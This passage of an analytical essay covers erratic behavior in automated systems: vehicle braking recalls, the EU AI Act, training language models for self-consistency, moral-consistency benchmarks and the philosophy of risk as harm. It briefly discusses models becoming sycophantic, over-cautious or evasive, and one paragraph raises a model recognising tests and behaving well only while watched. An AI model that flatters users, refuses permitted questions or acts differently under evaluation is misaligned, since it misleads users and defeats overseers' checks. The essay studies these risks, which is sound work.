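Within hours, Tesla canceled the update for cars that hadn't installed it, and in affected cars it switched off the emergency braking or restored older software. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault at will. This was fortunate, because many faults left in complex software are very hard to reproduce, since they depend on rare combinations of conditions. Tesla sent out corrected software the next day.

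Tesla then filed a recall, although the cars had already received the repair and the company knew of no crashes. InsideEVs quotes NHTSA as saying that a manufacturer must file a recall notice when it uses a wireless update to fix a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The duty depends on risk, so a company may have to recall cars that have never hurt anyone.

The second Tesla case was much larger. Drivers using cruise control or other automated driving features complained that their cars slowed suddenly with nothing visible in the lane ahead, typically by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that many complaints described sunny conditions with shadows on the road, which suggests that at least some of the braking was due to input sensitivity. Some of Tesla's data was also consistent with its switch in mid-2021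 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

NHTSA opened the investigation in February 2022, when it had 314 complaints and no reported crash. It eventually received 1,182 complaints and counted about 25,900 incidents once it included Tesla's records. These counts don't measure how common the problem was, partly because complaints rose around the time of media coverage and other public events. In early 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

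On June 29, 2026, NHTSA closed the case without requiring anything from Tesla, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The cars had stayed in their lanes and had not come to a complete stop, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA also concluded that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. It noted that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

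The two Tesla cases show that a large number of complaints isn't enough to bring about a recall. Because Tesla decided on the first recall itself, we can't tell from these cases exactly when the regulator considers a recall necessary.

### Two recalls that came after injuries

NHTSA opened investigations into Cruise and Zoox, which operated self-driving vehicles, after people were hurt. NHTSA (2022) listed three crashes and two injuries when it opened the Cruise investigation. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the Zoox investigation followed two collisions that injured motorcyclists.

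NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) describes an analysis of 7,632 times Cruise vehicles braked hard. NHTSA selected them by measures such as how quickly the vehicle slowed, without considering whether the braking was appropriate, so the total includes justified stops. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes. In the four that caused injuries, the injured included road users with little protection, such as cyclists or motorcyclists.

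Cruise argued that unexpected braking was rare and that software updates had already reduced it significantly. NHTSA asked for a recall in July 2024. Cruise (2024) disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but agreed to file a recall to end the investigation. It reported eight collisions that might be related. NHTSA closed the case that August.

The Zoox recall had a similar history. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to the company's vehicles and quotes Zoox's admission that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously". NHTSA (2025) explains in its recall notice that the vehicles might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox had updated all affected vehicles by November 2024, four months before it filed the recall, and NHTSA closed its investigation in March 2025.

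It is debatable how erratic these vehicles were. Engineers could partly predict the hard braking once they knew that a cyclist near a crosswalk could trigger it, so the fault may have been a bad rule more than random variation. But a motorcyclist following a Zoox vehicle would not know the rule and would face the same danger either way. The recalls addressed unnecessary braking whether or not the software would have braked again in identical circumstances.

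### Consistency in European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their working lives. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A developer can break these rules even if no one has been hurt.

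Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't clearly require a system to give the same answer every time. A hiring model that is right about 90% of applicants every month has consistent accuracy, even if it would change some of its decisions on a second run. The robustness requirement may cover some of that variation, but how much is debatable. Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't cover an erratic recipe chatbot.

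The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 in areas such as hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

### A hazard or a wrong in itself?

US vehicle regulators treat erratic braking as a hazard. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* identifies the danger as a collision with a road user following close behind, and the other recalls describe similar risks. None of them describes unnecessary braking as a fault that would need correcting if there were no risk of a collision.

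NHTSA took the same approach to Cruise vehicles that stopped and would not move, judging the stops by the risk they created rather than by whether the vehicle had a good reason to stop. It found that the risk depended heavily on where a vehicle had stopped and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. None of the stoppages it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury.

In the phantom braking case, NHTSA accepted that the sudden slowing was "concerning to the drivers", but this did not persuade it to act. Drivers' distress supports the causal claim, but a vehicle regulator may give little weight to distress that doesn't make a crash more likely.

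The demand for deterministic flight software comes closest to treating erratic behavior as wrong in itself, because a manufacturer can't meet it by showing a clean accident record. But its only purpose could still be to prevent accidents, even if it applies to every flight. The same is true of the penalties on jerky motion.

Erratic behavior that could plausibly lead to an accident is therefore a hazard, and so a safety problem, before any accident happens. This leaves open whether exposing people to a risk already harms them, and whether behavior that poses no risk could be a harm. What vehicle regulators do is only weak evidence against the intrinsic claim, because their job is to prevent crashes and injuries. Even an official who thought pointless braking was bad in itself would have to show that it endangered someone before requiring a recall.

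## When is inconsistency acceptable, and what is lost by training it away?

People sometimes want a language model's answers to vary. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published two position papers, both co-authored by Itamar Pres, that seem to take opposite positions on whether models should be consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, want developers to train models not to contradict themselves. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, argue that models should sometimes be inconsistent about morality.

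### Scoring answers together

Developers usually train a language model on one answer at a time, either by having it imitate an example answer or by rewarding it for its own. Neither method compares answers to different questions, so two answers can each score well while contradicting each other.

Pres and colleagues illustrate this with MSG, a flavor enhancer. One user asks, "MSG is safe and just adds flavor, right?" and the model agrees that it's safe. Another asks whether MSG is harmful, and the model agrees again, advising against eating too much. Someone who rates only one of these conversations may see nothing wrong, because the model's sycophancy, its tendency to go along with whatever the user already believes, shows up only when the two answers are compared.

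Their remedy is a function, φ, that scores related questions and answers together. For questions *x*₁ and *x*₂ with answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, a simple version is

φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) = 0 if the answers fit together, or −1 if they conflict

The developer decides which questions are related and which answers to them are consistent. To catch sycophancy, the developer pairs questions that mean the same thing but reveal different opinions, and requires their answers to match in meaning. If φ averages −0.3 over many such pairs, 30% of the pairs conflict.

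One way to use φ is to train the model to maximize

L + λE[φ]

Here L is the usual training objective, E[φ] is the average of φ, and λ is the weight given to consistency. Suppose raters give 1 point to an agreeable answer about MSG and 0.8 to a balanced one. Two agreeable answers earn 2 points but conflict, so the pair is worth 2 − λ. Two balanced answers are worth 1.6, so the model scores higher with them if λ is more than 0.4.

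Developers can also use φ to require answers to change, so that when a model learns a new fact, its answers to related questions change to match. Pres and colleagues give the example of teaching a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, after which it should reject statements that contradict this. But this "fact" is false, since four emperors have followed Meiji. A model that made all its other answers fit would become more consistent but less accurate, because it would have to deny that Hirohito was one of those four.

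### Consistent but useless

A model can get a perfect consistency score from φ by calling MSG deadly no matter who asks, or by refusing to discuss food at all. Pres and colleagues foresee that models may avoid contradiction by becoming overly cautious. They suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers, or adding it at the end of training while limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behavior.

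In the MSG example, if raters give a refusal 0.2 points, two refusals earn 0.4, compared with 1.6 for balanced answers. This scoring should discourage evasiveness, which raters can recognize. It would do much less to discourage a confident error that the raters also believe.

Someone might object that φ only moves the problem, since developers now have to specify which questions are related and which answers conflict. Pres and colleagues reply that it's easier to tell whether two answers conflict than to write a good answer, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is convincing for MSG but less so for moral questions, where people disagree about which differences between cases matter.

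The choice of pairs matters a great deal. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani, which found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models set up to study such faults. If a sycophantic model agrees with a user however the user phrases the question, a test that varies only the phrasing will find no conflict, so the test has to vary the user's opinion as well.

An appendix to the March 2026 preprint discusses the risk that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere could lead a model to represent itself as a single thing with its own tendencies and history. Such a model might be better at recognizing tests, and could behave well only during them. Pres and colleagues answer that a model that reliably describes its own behavior should be easier to oversee, and that deception becomes harder to sustain across many kinds of situations. Their answer is more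 a hope than a finding, since trainers can compare only the situations they can construct, and a model that detects tests might behave the same way in all of those.

They also do not settle when consistency training makes a model robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid. They say they don't want perfectly consistent models.

### Good reasons for moral inconsistency

Santa Clara University's *Consistency and Ethics* argues that moral standards should be consistent because contradictory standards leave people not knowing what to do, just as nobody can obey the instruction "Open the window but don't open the window".

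Stenseke and colleagues agree that consistency is desirable but deny that it should always take priority. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each one, inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. They propose that a model may depart from consistency if it has recognizable moral or contextual reasons and makes those reasons transparent. A model that changes its moral advice at random would meet neither condition.

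Strict consistency is sometimes a mistake. A chatbot that generally tells people to keep their promises should tell a parent to break a promise to have lunch with a friend if the parent's child is in the hospital. Two patients with the same illness may need different advice about a feeding tube because one wants every possible treatment and the other wants to die at home. A model should also be able to change its view of animal farming after hearing a better argument, even if that means contradicting what it said before.

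None of this is erratic behavior, because a relevant difference explains each change. Conflicts between principles are a harder case. A model might accept both that doctors should tell patients the truth and that they should spare patients pointless distress, without a rule that settles every conflict between them. Someone could call that incoherent or see it as an accurate picture of morality.

*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* takes the more tolerant view. It argues that ethicists' common reverence for coherence is misplaced, while still giving objective moral truth a central place. So a person can doubt that a good moral theory must be free of conflict without thinking that morality is a matter of taste.

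Queloz (2025) applies a similar doubt to AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome errors in their training data because truths form a relatively simple web that lies don't fit into. If he is right, removing contradictions should also tend to remove falsehoods. Queloz questions whether this works for truths about what people ought to do or value, which may not form such a neat system. If they don't, a model that removed every moral conflict from its views might lose something true.

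### Do the two positions conflict?

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A developer who counts patients' wishes as relevant won't treat two patients with different wishes as a matching pair, so φ won't penalize different advice about the feeding tube. Pres and colleagues include a version for users with different values, in which users who share a set of principles should get matching answers and those whose principles conflict should get answers that follow their own. They add that people should choose their own group, and that the model shouldn't infer it from attributes such as race.

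The two approaches still differ when a good reason comes up that nobody foresaw. A developer has to define the related pairs before training, whereas Stenseke and colleagues would let a model respond to a reason that appears only in the case at hand, provided it explains itself. A developer could try to combine the two by having φ score the explanations too, so that two different answers pass if the model gives a relevant reason for the difference.

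But a model can explain a decision well even when it might just as easily have decided the other way, as the contradictory legal opinions in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment showed. Pres and colleagues warn that plausible explanations easily sway people. They also describe a check for a model's written reasoning, in which testers change a factor presented there as decisive and see whether the answer changes as it should. A model that passed this check could be inconsistent, in the way Stenseke and colleagues allow, without being erratic.

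### What do tests of moral consistency count as a fault?

Stenseke and colleagues criticize recent benchmarks for treating moral consistency as good without qualification, which they call misguided and potentially counterproductive. Some tests deserve this criticism. *Do language models have consistent moral views*, a small experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, put ten dilemmas to three models, three times each, then gave them a strong argument for the opposite answer and asked again. A model counted as fully stable if it answered "yes" three times before the argument and three times after, so a model that ignored good arguments would count as more stable than one that changed its answers because of them.

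A model that gives in to any argument isn't reasoning well either. To check for this, testers would need to try both strong and weak arguments and see whether only the strong ones change its answers.

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into a much larger test. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each simulated user described a dilemma and gave one reason for acting and one against. The team then varied things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, which answer the user favored, and whether the user also talked about the weather.

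The weather did not affect the models' verdicts, but changing the order of the reasons changed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the reasons over two messages changed it in 10% to 24%. When users stated their own view, the models shifted toward it by up to 6.5% on average. Their justifications changed as well as their verdicts, a pattern the team calls moral deliberative sycophancy.

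Tennant and colleagues don't count every change as a fault. In some conversations, the user added a relevant new fact. For example, after the model advised a user to expose a resort's unethical practices, the user might reply that they had no Wi-Fi and were leaving in two hours. The team regards a model that doesn't account for such facts as too rigid. This is close to what Stenseke and colleagues ask for.

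The team compares a changed verdict to a claim that 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5. We can see that something is wrong there without checking the working. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sum has one right answer and the team chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. A model that finds the reasons evenly balanced must still choose if the user insists on a decision, and a very small influence can change its choice. It should be able to tell the user every time that the decision is close.

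Some of the changes may also be run-to-run variation. The team set the temperature to zero but used only one random seed per model because of the cost, and notes that even these settings don't make commercial models fully deterministic. Repeating identical conversations would show how often the verdict varies between runs.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report much higher figures. They asked three small open models to reason within one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, and gave each model three versions of each scenario. They used a language model and human annotators to translate the responses into formal logic, then checked pairs of responses for contradictions. In the worst case, 78% of pairs were contradictory.

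With this way of counting, a high rate of inconsistency can come from a single odd response. If two of three responses agree and the third conflicts with both, two of the three pairs are contradictory, which gives a rate of 67%. Some of the versions also differed slightly in the moral tensions they reflected, not only in style, and the largest model had only 20 billion parameters. Nokhiz and colleagues treat incoherence as a basic obstacle to aligning AI with human values, since a developer can't align a system whose commitments keep changing. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, and notes that the people these agents serve may hold irreconcilable views.

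An apparent change in a model's moral view may have nothing to do with morality. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-4o had rarely given the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. The model often refused to advise when asked "Should I...?", but gave the utilitarian answer 99% of the time when asked whether the act was morally permissible. The earlier study had mistaken a safety refusal, triggered by the wording, for a moral commitment. The two questions also differ slightly in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

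Models can also be too uniform. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which models recognized that dilemmas were difficult but then resolved them in ways that didn't fit that difficulty. A model that always gives the same answer to an evenly balanced dilemma would do well on most consistency tests, but its users may wrongly believe that it weighed their case.

### Models that agree with their own mistakes

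Developers often have a language model check its own work, for example by writing code and then reviewing it. If the model makes a mistake in 10% of cases and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of those mistakes, mistakes get through in only 1% of cases. If the reviewer shares all of the writer's misunderstandings, it approves the mistakes in the full 10%.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often models agree with themselves. They asked ten models to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to answer its own question. Some models could write the question but not answer it correctly. Twelve tests of this kind, covering 491 concepts, gave each model a consistency score, where 0 is chance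 and 1 is perfect agreement.

They then compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on a standard medical exam. A 0.1 higher consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

This result is easy to overstate because it comes from comparing ten models, which may differ in many other ways. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not significantly more prone to mistakes. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests, which checks whether a model will approve an answer that rests on incomplete reasoning. Approving such an answer resembles a common medical mistake in the collection, where a model points a patient in the right direction but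 leaves out the warning signs that call for urgent care.

A tendency to say yes could explain part of the pattern. A model that approves whatever it reads will usually agree with its own work and also accept incomplete advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

The study therefore shows only that a developer can't assume the most self-consistent model is the safest, not that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous. Choosing the least consistent model would be no better. A reviewer that approved or rejected work by tossing a coin would catch half of the mistakes but also reject half of the good work.

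### What variation is good for

Varied attempts are valuable when something other than the model can check them. Suppose a coding agent has a 30% chance of fixing any given bug, and the project has reliable tests. Ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one working fix, because 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.03. A deterministic agent that fixes the same 30% of bugs every time gains nothing from trying again. The unsteady agent that solved 99 tasks out of 100 at least once in five attempts would be very useful to this project, but dangerous for an airline that lets its agent act on the first attempt.

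In creative work, variety is often the goal. If ten people ask a deterministic model for a bakery name in the same words, they will all get the same name. We wouldn't call a model erratic for suggesting ten different ones. Developers who use φ could exclude creative requests or define φ to reward varied answers.

Variation also keeps copies of a model from failing together. Imagine that 1,000 pharmacies use software that has a 1% chance each day of wrongly rejecting prescriptions. If the failures are independent, about 10 pharmacies have trouble on a typical day, and their customers can use another pharmacy nearby. If every pharmacy runs an identical copy that reacts the same way to a change in drug labels, all 1,000 may fail together on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but customers can't switch to another of these pharmacies when all of them fail at once.

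With identical copies, engineers can find a fault once and fix it everywhere. This advantage is greatest when the first failure is mild enough to learn from.

Using models from different companies may not add much variety in either mistakes or values. Earlier work suggests that the models share mistakes, and *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaite, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) found that different language models had similar moral preferences but did not apply them consistently. Someone who asks a second chatbot for moral advice may therefore get less of a second opinion than they expect.

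Disagreement between answers is also a warning that one of them is wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe a method called SelfCheckGPT that uses this disagreement to detect invented facts. If a model has learned a person's birth date, its repeated answers should agree, while an invented date is more likely to change. Training a model to repeat the same invented date would remove the warning without correcting the error.

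### Which remedy removes which kind of variation?

Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation between runs, and adding deterministic serving removes it. Neither stops a model from telling two users what each wants to hear about MSG, because the users ask different questions. Each user would get the same bad answer whenever they repeated their own question.

With majority voting, the system samples several answers and returns the most common one. If a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two single answers disagree 18% of the time, but two majority votes of five answers each disagree less than 2% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the model is evenly split, since the majority is then as random as a single answer.

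Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers can make it more accurate while hiding its remaining errors. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions, with an 80% chance of answering each of 80 correctly and a 30% chance on each of the other 20. Single answers are right 70% of the time on average. With enough votes, the model gets nearly all of the 80 right and nearly all of the 20 wrong, so accuracy rises to about 80%. But two single answers to one of the 20 hard questions would disagree 42% of the time, while the voted answer is almost always the same wrong one. An operator can keep that disagreement visible by recording how the votes split instead of only which answer won.

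If every vote uses the same wording, the result still depends on that wording. A system could instead ask the model several paraphrases of the question, or versions that express opposite opinions, and count votes across all of them. That would reduce input sensitivity, as long as the rewrites keep everything relevant.

Consistency training is the only one of these remedies that changes the model itself. A developer can add φ to the training objective, or generate many answers, keep the ones that are consistent with one another, and train the model on those. It is uncertain how well this works beyond the kinds of pairs used in training. Pres and colleagues hope it will generalize, just as training on some instructions teaches models to follow others.

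| Remedy | Run-to-run variation | Input sensitivity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | Reduced | Unchanged | Less variety |
| Deterministic serving, with temperature zero or a fixed seed | Removed | Unchanged | Slower |
| Majority voting | Reduced, unless the model is evenly split | Reduced only if the votes cover different wordings | Several runs per answer, and hidden disagreement |
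| Consistency training | Reduced if the training compares repeated answers | Reduced for the kinds of change in the training pairs | May entrench errors or make the model too cautious |

It makes sense to combine deterministic serving with consistency training for an airline's refund agent, because customers with the same claim should get the same decision however they phrase it. But the airline should look for cases where the agent's decisions vary before training the variation away, since those are the cases a person most needs to check.

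Even very thorough training may leave some incoherence. *Incoherent Values?* tests whether models' preferences are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to an improved version of A, and the improved version to A. It finds that models' values are not yet fully coherent. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that models can never be fully coherent, because any system that works by predicting the next word will give inconsistent probabilities.

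For example, a model might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. If it paid 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't, it would spend $1.10, get back $1, and lose 10 cents whatever the weather. If Goldstein is right, consistency training cannot close every gap of this kind. But the gaps could become very small, and a model whose probabilities added up to 100.1% would be imperfectly rational but not noticeably erratic.

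## Can erratic behavior be a harm if nothing bad follows?

In a hypothetical case, two patients are asleep in a hospital, each connected to a pump that feeds a drug into a vein. Both pumps run the same faulty software, which makes the flow vary erratically. The variation is too slight to affect anyone's health, but each night the fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal surge. One pump has a valve that would stop a surge, but the other doesn't. No surge occurs that night. Both patients go home in the morning, the hospital scraps the pumps, and nobody ever finds out about the fault.

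The fault endangered only the patient whose pump had no valve. Neither patient was injured, upset or forced to change plans. Anyone who thinks the flickering harmed them needs an account of harm that explains how.

### Being worse off than otherwise

Bowen (2022) sets out the standard comparative account of harm in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*. On this account, an event harms someone if it leaves them with less wellbeing, all things considered, than they would have had without it. An erratic pump would therefore not harm a patient whose life would have gone equally well with a steady one.

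On this account, harm doesn't require fault. A falling tree can harm a person or a dog, and someone who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker. The account is easy to apply to machines because we don't have to decide whether a pump can have intentions. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) propose a formal definition of harm for use in algorithms. They argue that any definition based only on what actually happened will contradict basic intuitions in some cases.

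Some philosophers, including Perry (2003) in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, instead ask whether an event left someone worse off than they were before it. Perry cites a real case in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The owner would have lost the house even without the first fire, so the standard comparison seems to imply that whoever started it did no harm. Perry's comparison avoids this, because the owner had a house before the fires and none afterward. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a third view, that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off.

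None of these changes the result for the pumps, because the flickering didn't affect either patient's health. The result is also the same if we drop comparisons and count certain conditions, such as pain or a broken leg, as harmful in themselves, because the flickering didn't cause any such condition.

But these accounts leave open what makes a life go better or worse. Many people would say a friend's secret betrayal is bad for you even if you never learn of it. If something can be bad for people without their noticing, perhaps being at risk is bad for them too.

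### Do people lose anything by being at risk?

Philosophers call a risk "pure" if the threatened harm never happens and the person at risk never knows about it. In Bowen's main example, a woman goes into her housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the sleeping housemate, and leaves when no bullet fires. Bowen assumes that this matters morally, and the dispute is over whether it harmed the housemate.

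Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that a risk is itself a loss of wellbeing from the claim that it has harmful consequences. The claim that erratic behavior is itself a harm differs from the claim that it causes harm in much the same way.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that being at risk is a harm because people prefer not to be at risk, and it is bad for them when their preferences go unsatisfied. Exposing someone to a risk therefore makes them worse off. Adler, Finkelstein and Huang (2003), in *Preferences and Rational Choice*, infer from this that if two people are uninjured but only one was exposed to danger, that person is worse off. They also infer that someone who had a chance of a benefit has gained something even if the benefit never came, so a losing lottery ticket was still worth having.

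People often want things that are bad for them, which is an obvious difficulty for Finkelstein's view. Bowen's example is someone who wants cherry pie without knowing that they have become allergic to cherries. This suggests that what matters is what people would want if they knew the facts. But a patient who knew all the facts would know that the pump was not going to surge, and would have no reason to object to it. Bowen thinks the view can survive this objection, because "knowing the facts" could mean knowing the odds beforehand instead of the result afterward. A patient who knew only that the pump had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them would ask for a different pump.

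Bowen's own objection is harder to answer. He argues that satisfying a desire benefits people only if they want the thing for its own sake. If Dan wants snow so that he can go skiing, but never goes when it snows, the snow does him no good. Similarly, people want to avoid risks because they want to avoid injuries, and a patient who gets through the night uninjured already has what they wanted. Bowen tests this by imagining someone who wouldn't mind being injured because they would receive enough compensation for the injury and any anxiety about it. It would be odd for that person still to object to the risk.

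Bowen accepts that a few people may dislike risk for its own sake. But if the harm depended on that dislike, a round of Russian roulette would harm them but not a housemate who only wants to stay alive. Bowen finds this very implausible. Zhou (2024) defends a version of the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs* but describes it as widely unpopular.

The desire-based view could support the intrinsic claim if people want steadiness in machines for its own sake, as some people want their books in alphabetical order. Both pumps would then have frustrated the desire of a patient who wanted this. But most people want steady machines because unsteady ones may break down or hurt someone, and the valve removes most of that reason. The view would also imply that the same flicker harms a patient who wants steadiness but not one who doesn't care about it.

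Perry has a related reason for doubting that risk is a harm. According to Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017), Perry divides people's interests into core ones, such as life, health, autonomy and dignity, and others that derive from them, and he thinks only a setback to a core interest is a harm. The interest in not being at risk of injury derives from the interest in not being injured, so on his view a risk that never leads to injury sets back only a derived interest and so is not a harm. Placani replies that Perry assumes his conclusion by supposing from the start that the risk affects no core interest.

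### Lost options and lost dignity

The philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that risk affects a core interest, autonomy. He starts from Joseph Raz's view that people can direct their own lives only if they have enough acceptable options. A danger can make an option unacceptable. If someone lays a trap on a path, nobody can use the path safely, and Oberdiek thinks this sets back the interests of even a walker who takes another path and never hears of the trap.

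On this view, erratic behavior can do more harm than regular behavior. Suppose a robot arm sweeps across a factory aisle for one minute in every ten. If it keeps to a timetable, a worker can safely use the aisle for the other nine minutes. If it sweeps at random, she can't count on any minute being safe. The arm spends the same time in the aisle either way, but she has fewer safe options when its movement is erratic.

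However, Oberdiek's account doesn't easily cover people who have no options to lose. Placani points out that firing a gun at someone in a coma doesn't restrict their movements, but is surely as serious as firing at someone awake. Bowen raises the same problem for babies and for the sleeping housemate. The pump patients were asleep too, so it is hard to say which of their options the fault removed.

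Bowen also questions whether autonomy requires a range of options. Suppose someone chooses between two doors, not knowing that one is locked, and picks the open one. On Oberdiek's view, whoever locked the other door reduced her autonomy. On some other theories, she chose freely unless she chose her door because she had no acceptable alternative. The worker who never meant to use the aisle is in a similar position.

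Placani bases her own account on dignity. She argues that people have an interest in others respecting their moral worth, and that anyone who sets out to injure someone damages that interest before any injury occurs. In one example, a woman is about to shoot her mother when a car gets in the way, so she never fires. Placani thinks the mother is worse off anyway, because her daughter has made her a target.

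Bowen objects that exposing people to danger is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty. The account based on disrespect also treats equal dangers differently, since a person who may drop a tree on someone shows them disrespect, but a tree that may fall on them in the wind doesn't.

Placani limits her claim to people who intend harm, and a pump has no intentions. She allows that reckless or negligent risks may also damage dignity, so her view might cover a manufacturer that knew about the surges and still sold the pump without a valve. The insult would then be the manufacturer's indifference to the patient's life. A company that fitted a valve because it knew its software was unreliable does not seem to insult the patient in a similar way.

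### Can a mere chance set anyone back?

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) argues that all three defenses fail because a probability can't interfere with anyone's interests. Sometimes a probability only measures what someone believes. Rowe imagines that Beth loads one round into a six-shooter, aims at Adam and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that he has a 1 in 6 chance of dying, but the round is a blank. Rowe says the danger to Adam exists only in Beth's mind, and her belief can't set back his interests.

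Other probabilities are facts about the world. In another of Rowe's examples, Beth points a gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine with 20 balls, so that the gun will fire if the machine draws number 13. Rowe asks when the risk begins to harm Adam. It can't be before Beth starts the machine, because there is no risk yet, or when the ball comes out, because by then the outcome is settled.

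The remaining possibility is that the risk harms Adam while the balls are tumbling. Rowe supposes that a perfect predictor knows number 13 will not come up. A guardian who knew of the prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. If the risk itself harmed Adam, stopping it should be worth something.

Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the example contains no risk. He takes an objective probability to be the best judgment anyone could make from all the relevant facts. If someone could predict the draw with certainty, the probability of number 13 was zero and Adam was never in danger. If nobody could, Adam was in danger, and the guardian may have had a reason to pay.

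Stefánsson compares risk to temperature. The facts determine both, and either can make it unsafe for someone to go for a run, whether or not they know it. He describes a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition, but he thinks the risk may still have set back her interest in safety. Perry could answer that her interest in safety is only an interest in not having a heart attack, and the woman never had one. Much of the debate depends on whether safety is worth having for its own sake.

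The woman's case closely resembles that of the patient without a valve. But under Stefánsson's definition, software may put people at risk less often. Some erratic behavior has causes that an ideal observer could work out, such as rounding errors that depend on how many requests a server is handling. If that observer could have ruled out a surge that night, the patient was never at risk in Stefánsson's sense, even though the engineers' best estimate was 1 in 1,000.

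Even if Stefánsson is right, the harm is the danger, and erratic behavior counts only because it comes with danger. A perfectly steady pump with the same chance of a fatal surge would have harmed its patient just as much, while the pump with the valve would have harmed nobody.

### Counting the same harm twice

If risk is a harm, a greater risk should presumably be a greater harm. Bowen shows that this creates a problem when the risked harm actually happens. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and one person has a 50% chance of receiving it while another has a 25% chance. As a rough measure, the risk alone then does 50 units of harm to the first person and 25 to the second.

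| | Person with 50% risk | Person with 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm if there is a shock, adding risk and injury | 150 | 125 |
| Total harm if there is a shock, with the risk absorbed | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes, with the risk absorbed | 50 | 75 |

If both people get the shock, adding the harm of the risk to the harm of the shock implies that the first person suffered more. Bowen thinks this is plainly wrong, because both got the same shock. Finkelstein and Placani reply that an injury absorbs the harm of the risk that led to it, as a plant includes the seed it grew from. This makes the two people's total harms equal, but it also implies that the same shock makes one person worse off by 50 and the other by 75, which Bowen finds no more believable.

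The claim that erratic behavior is a harm in itself has the same problem. Suppose two patients receive identical overdoses, one from a pump that surged at random and the other from a steady pump that somebody set too high. If the claim is true, the first patient was harmed more than the second and should perhaps get more compensation. That is hard to accept if neither patient noticed anything unusual before the overdose.

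Double counting can also distort decisions. Suppose a hospital expects an erratic pump to cost $400 a year in accidents, repairs and nurses' time, and a steady one to cost $450 because it needs more maintenance. If the $400 already covers everything bad about the erratic pump, adding a $100 penalty for erratic behavior counts some of that harm twice. The hospital would then choose the steady pump and spend an extra $50 a year for no benefit.

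Someone who holds the intrinsic claim will say that the erratic behavior is itself a harm and is missing from the $400 total. Arithmetic can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the total should include.

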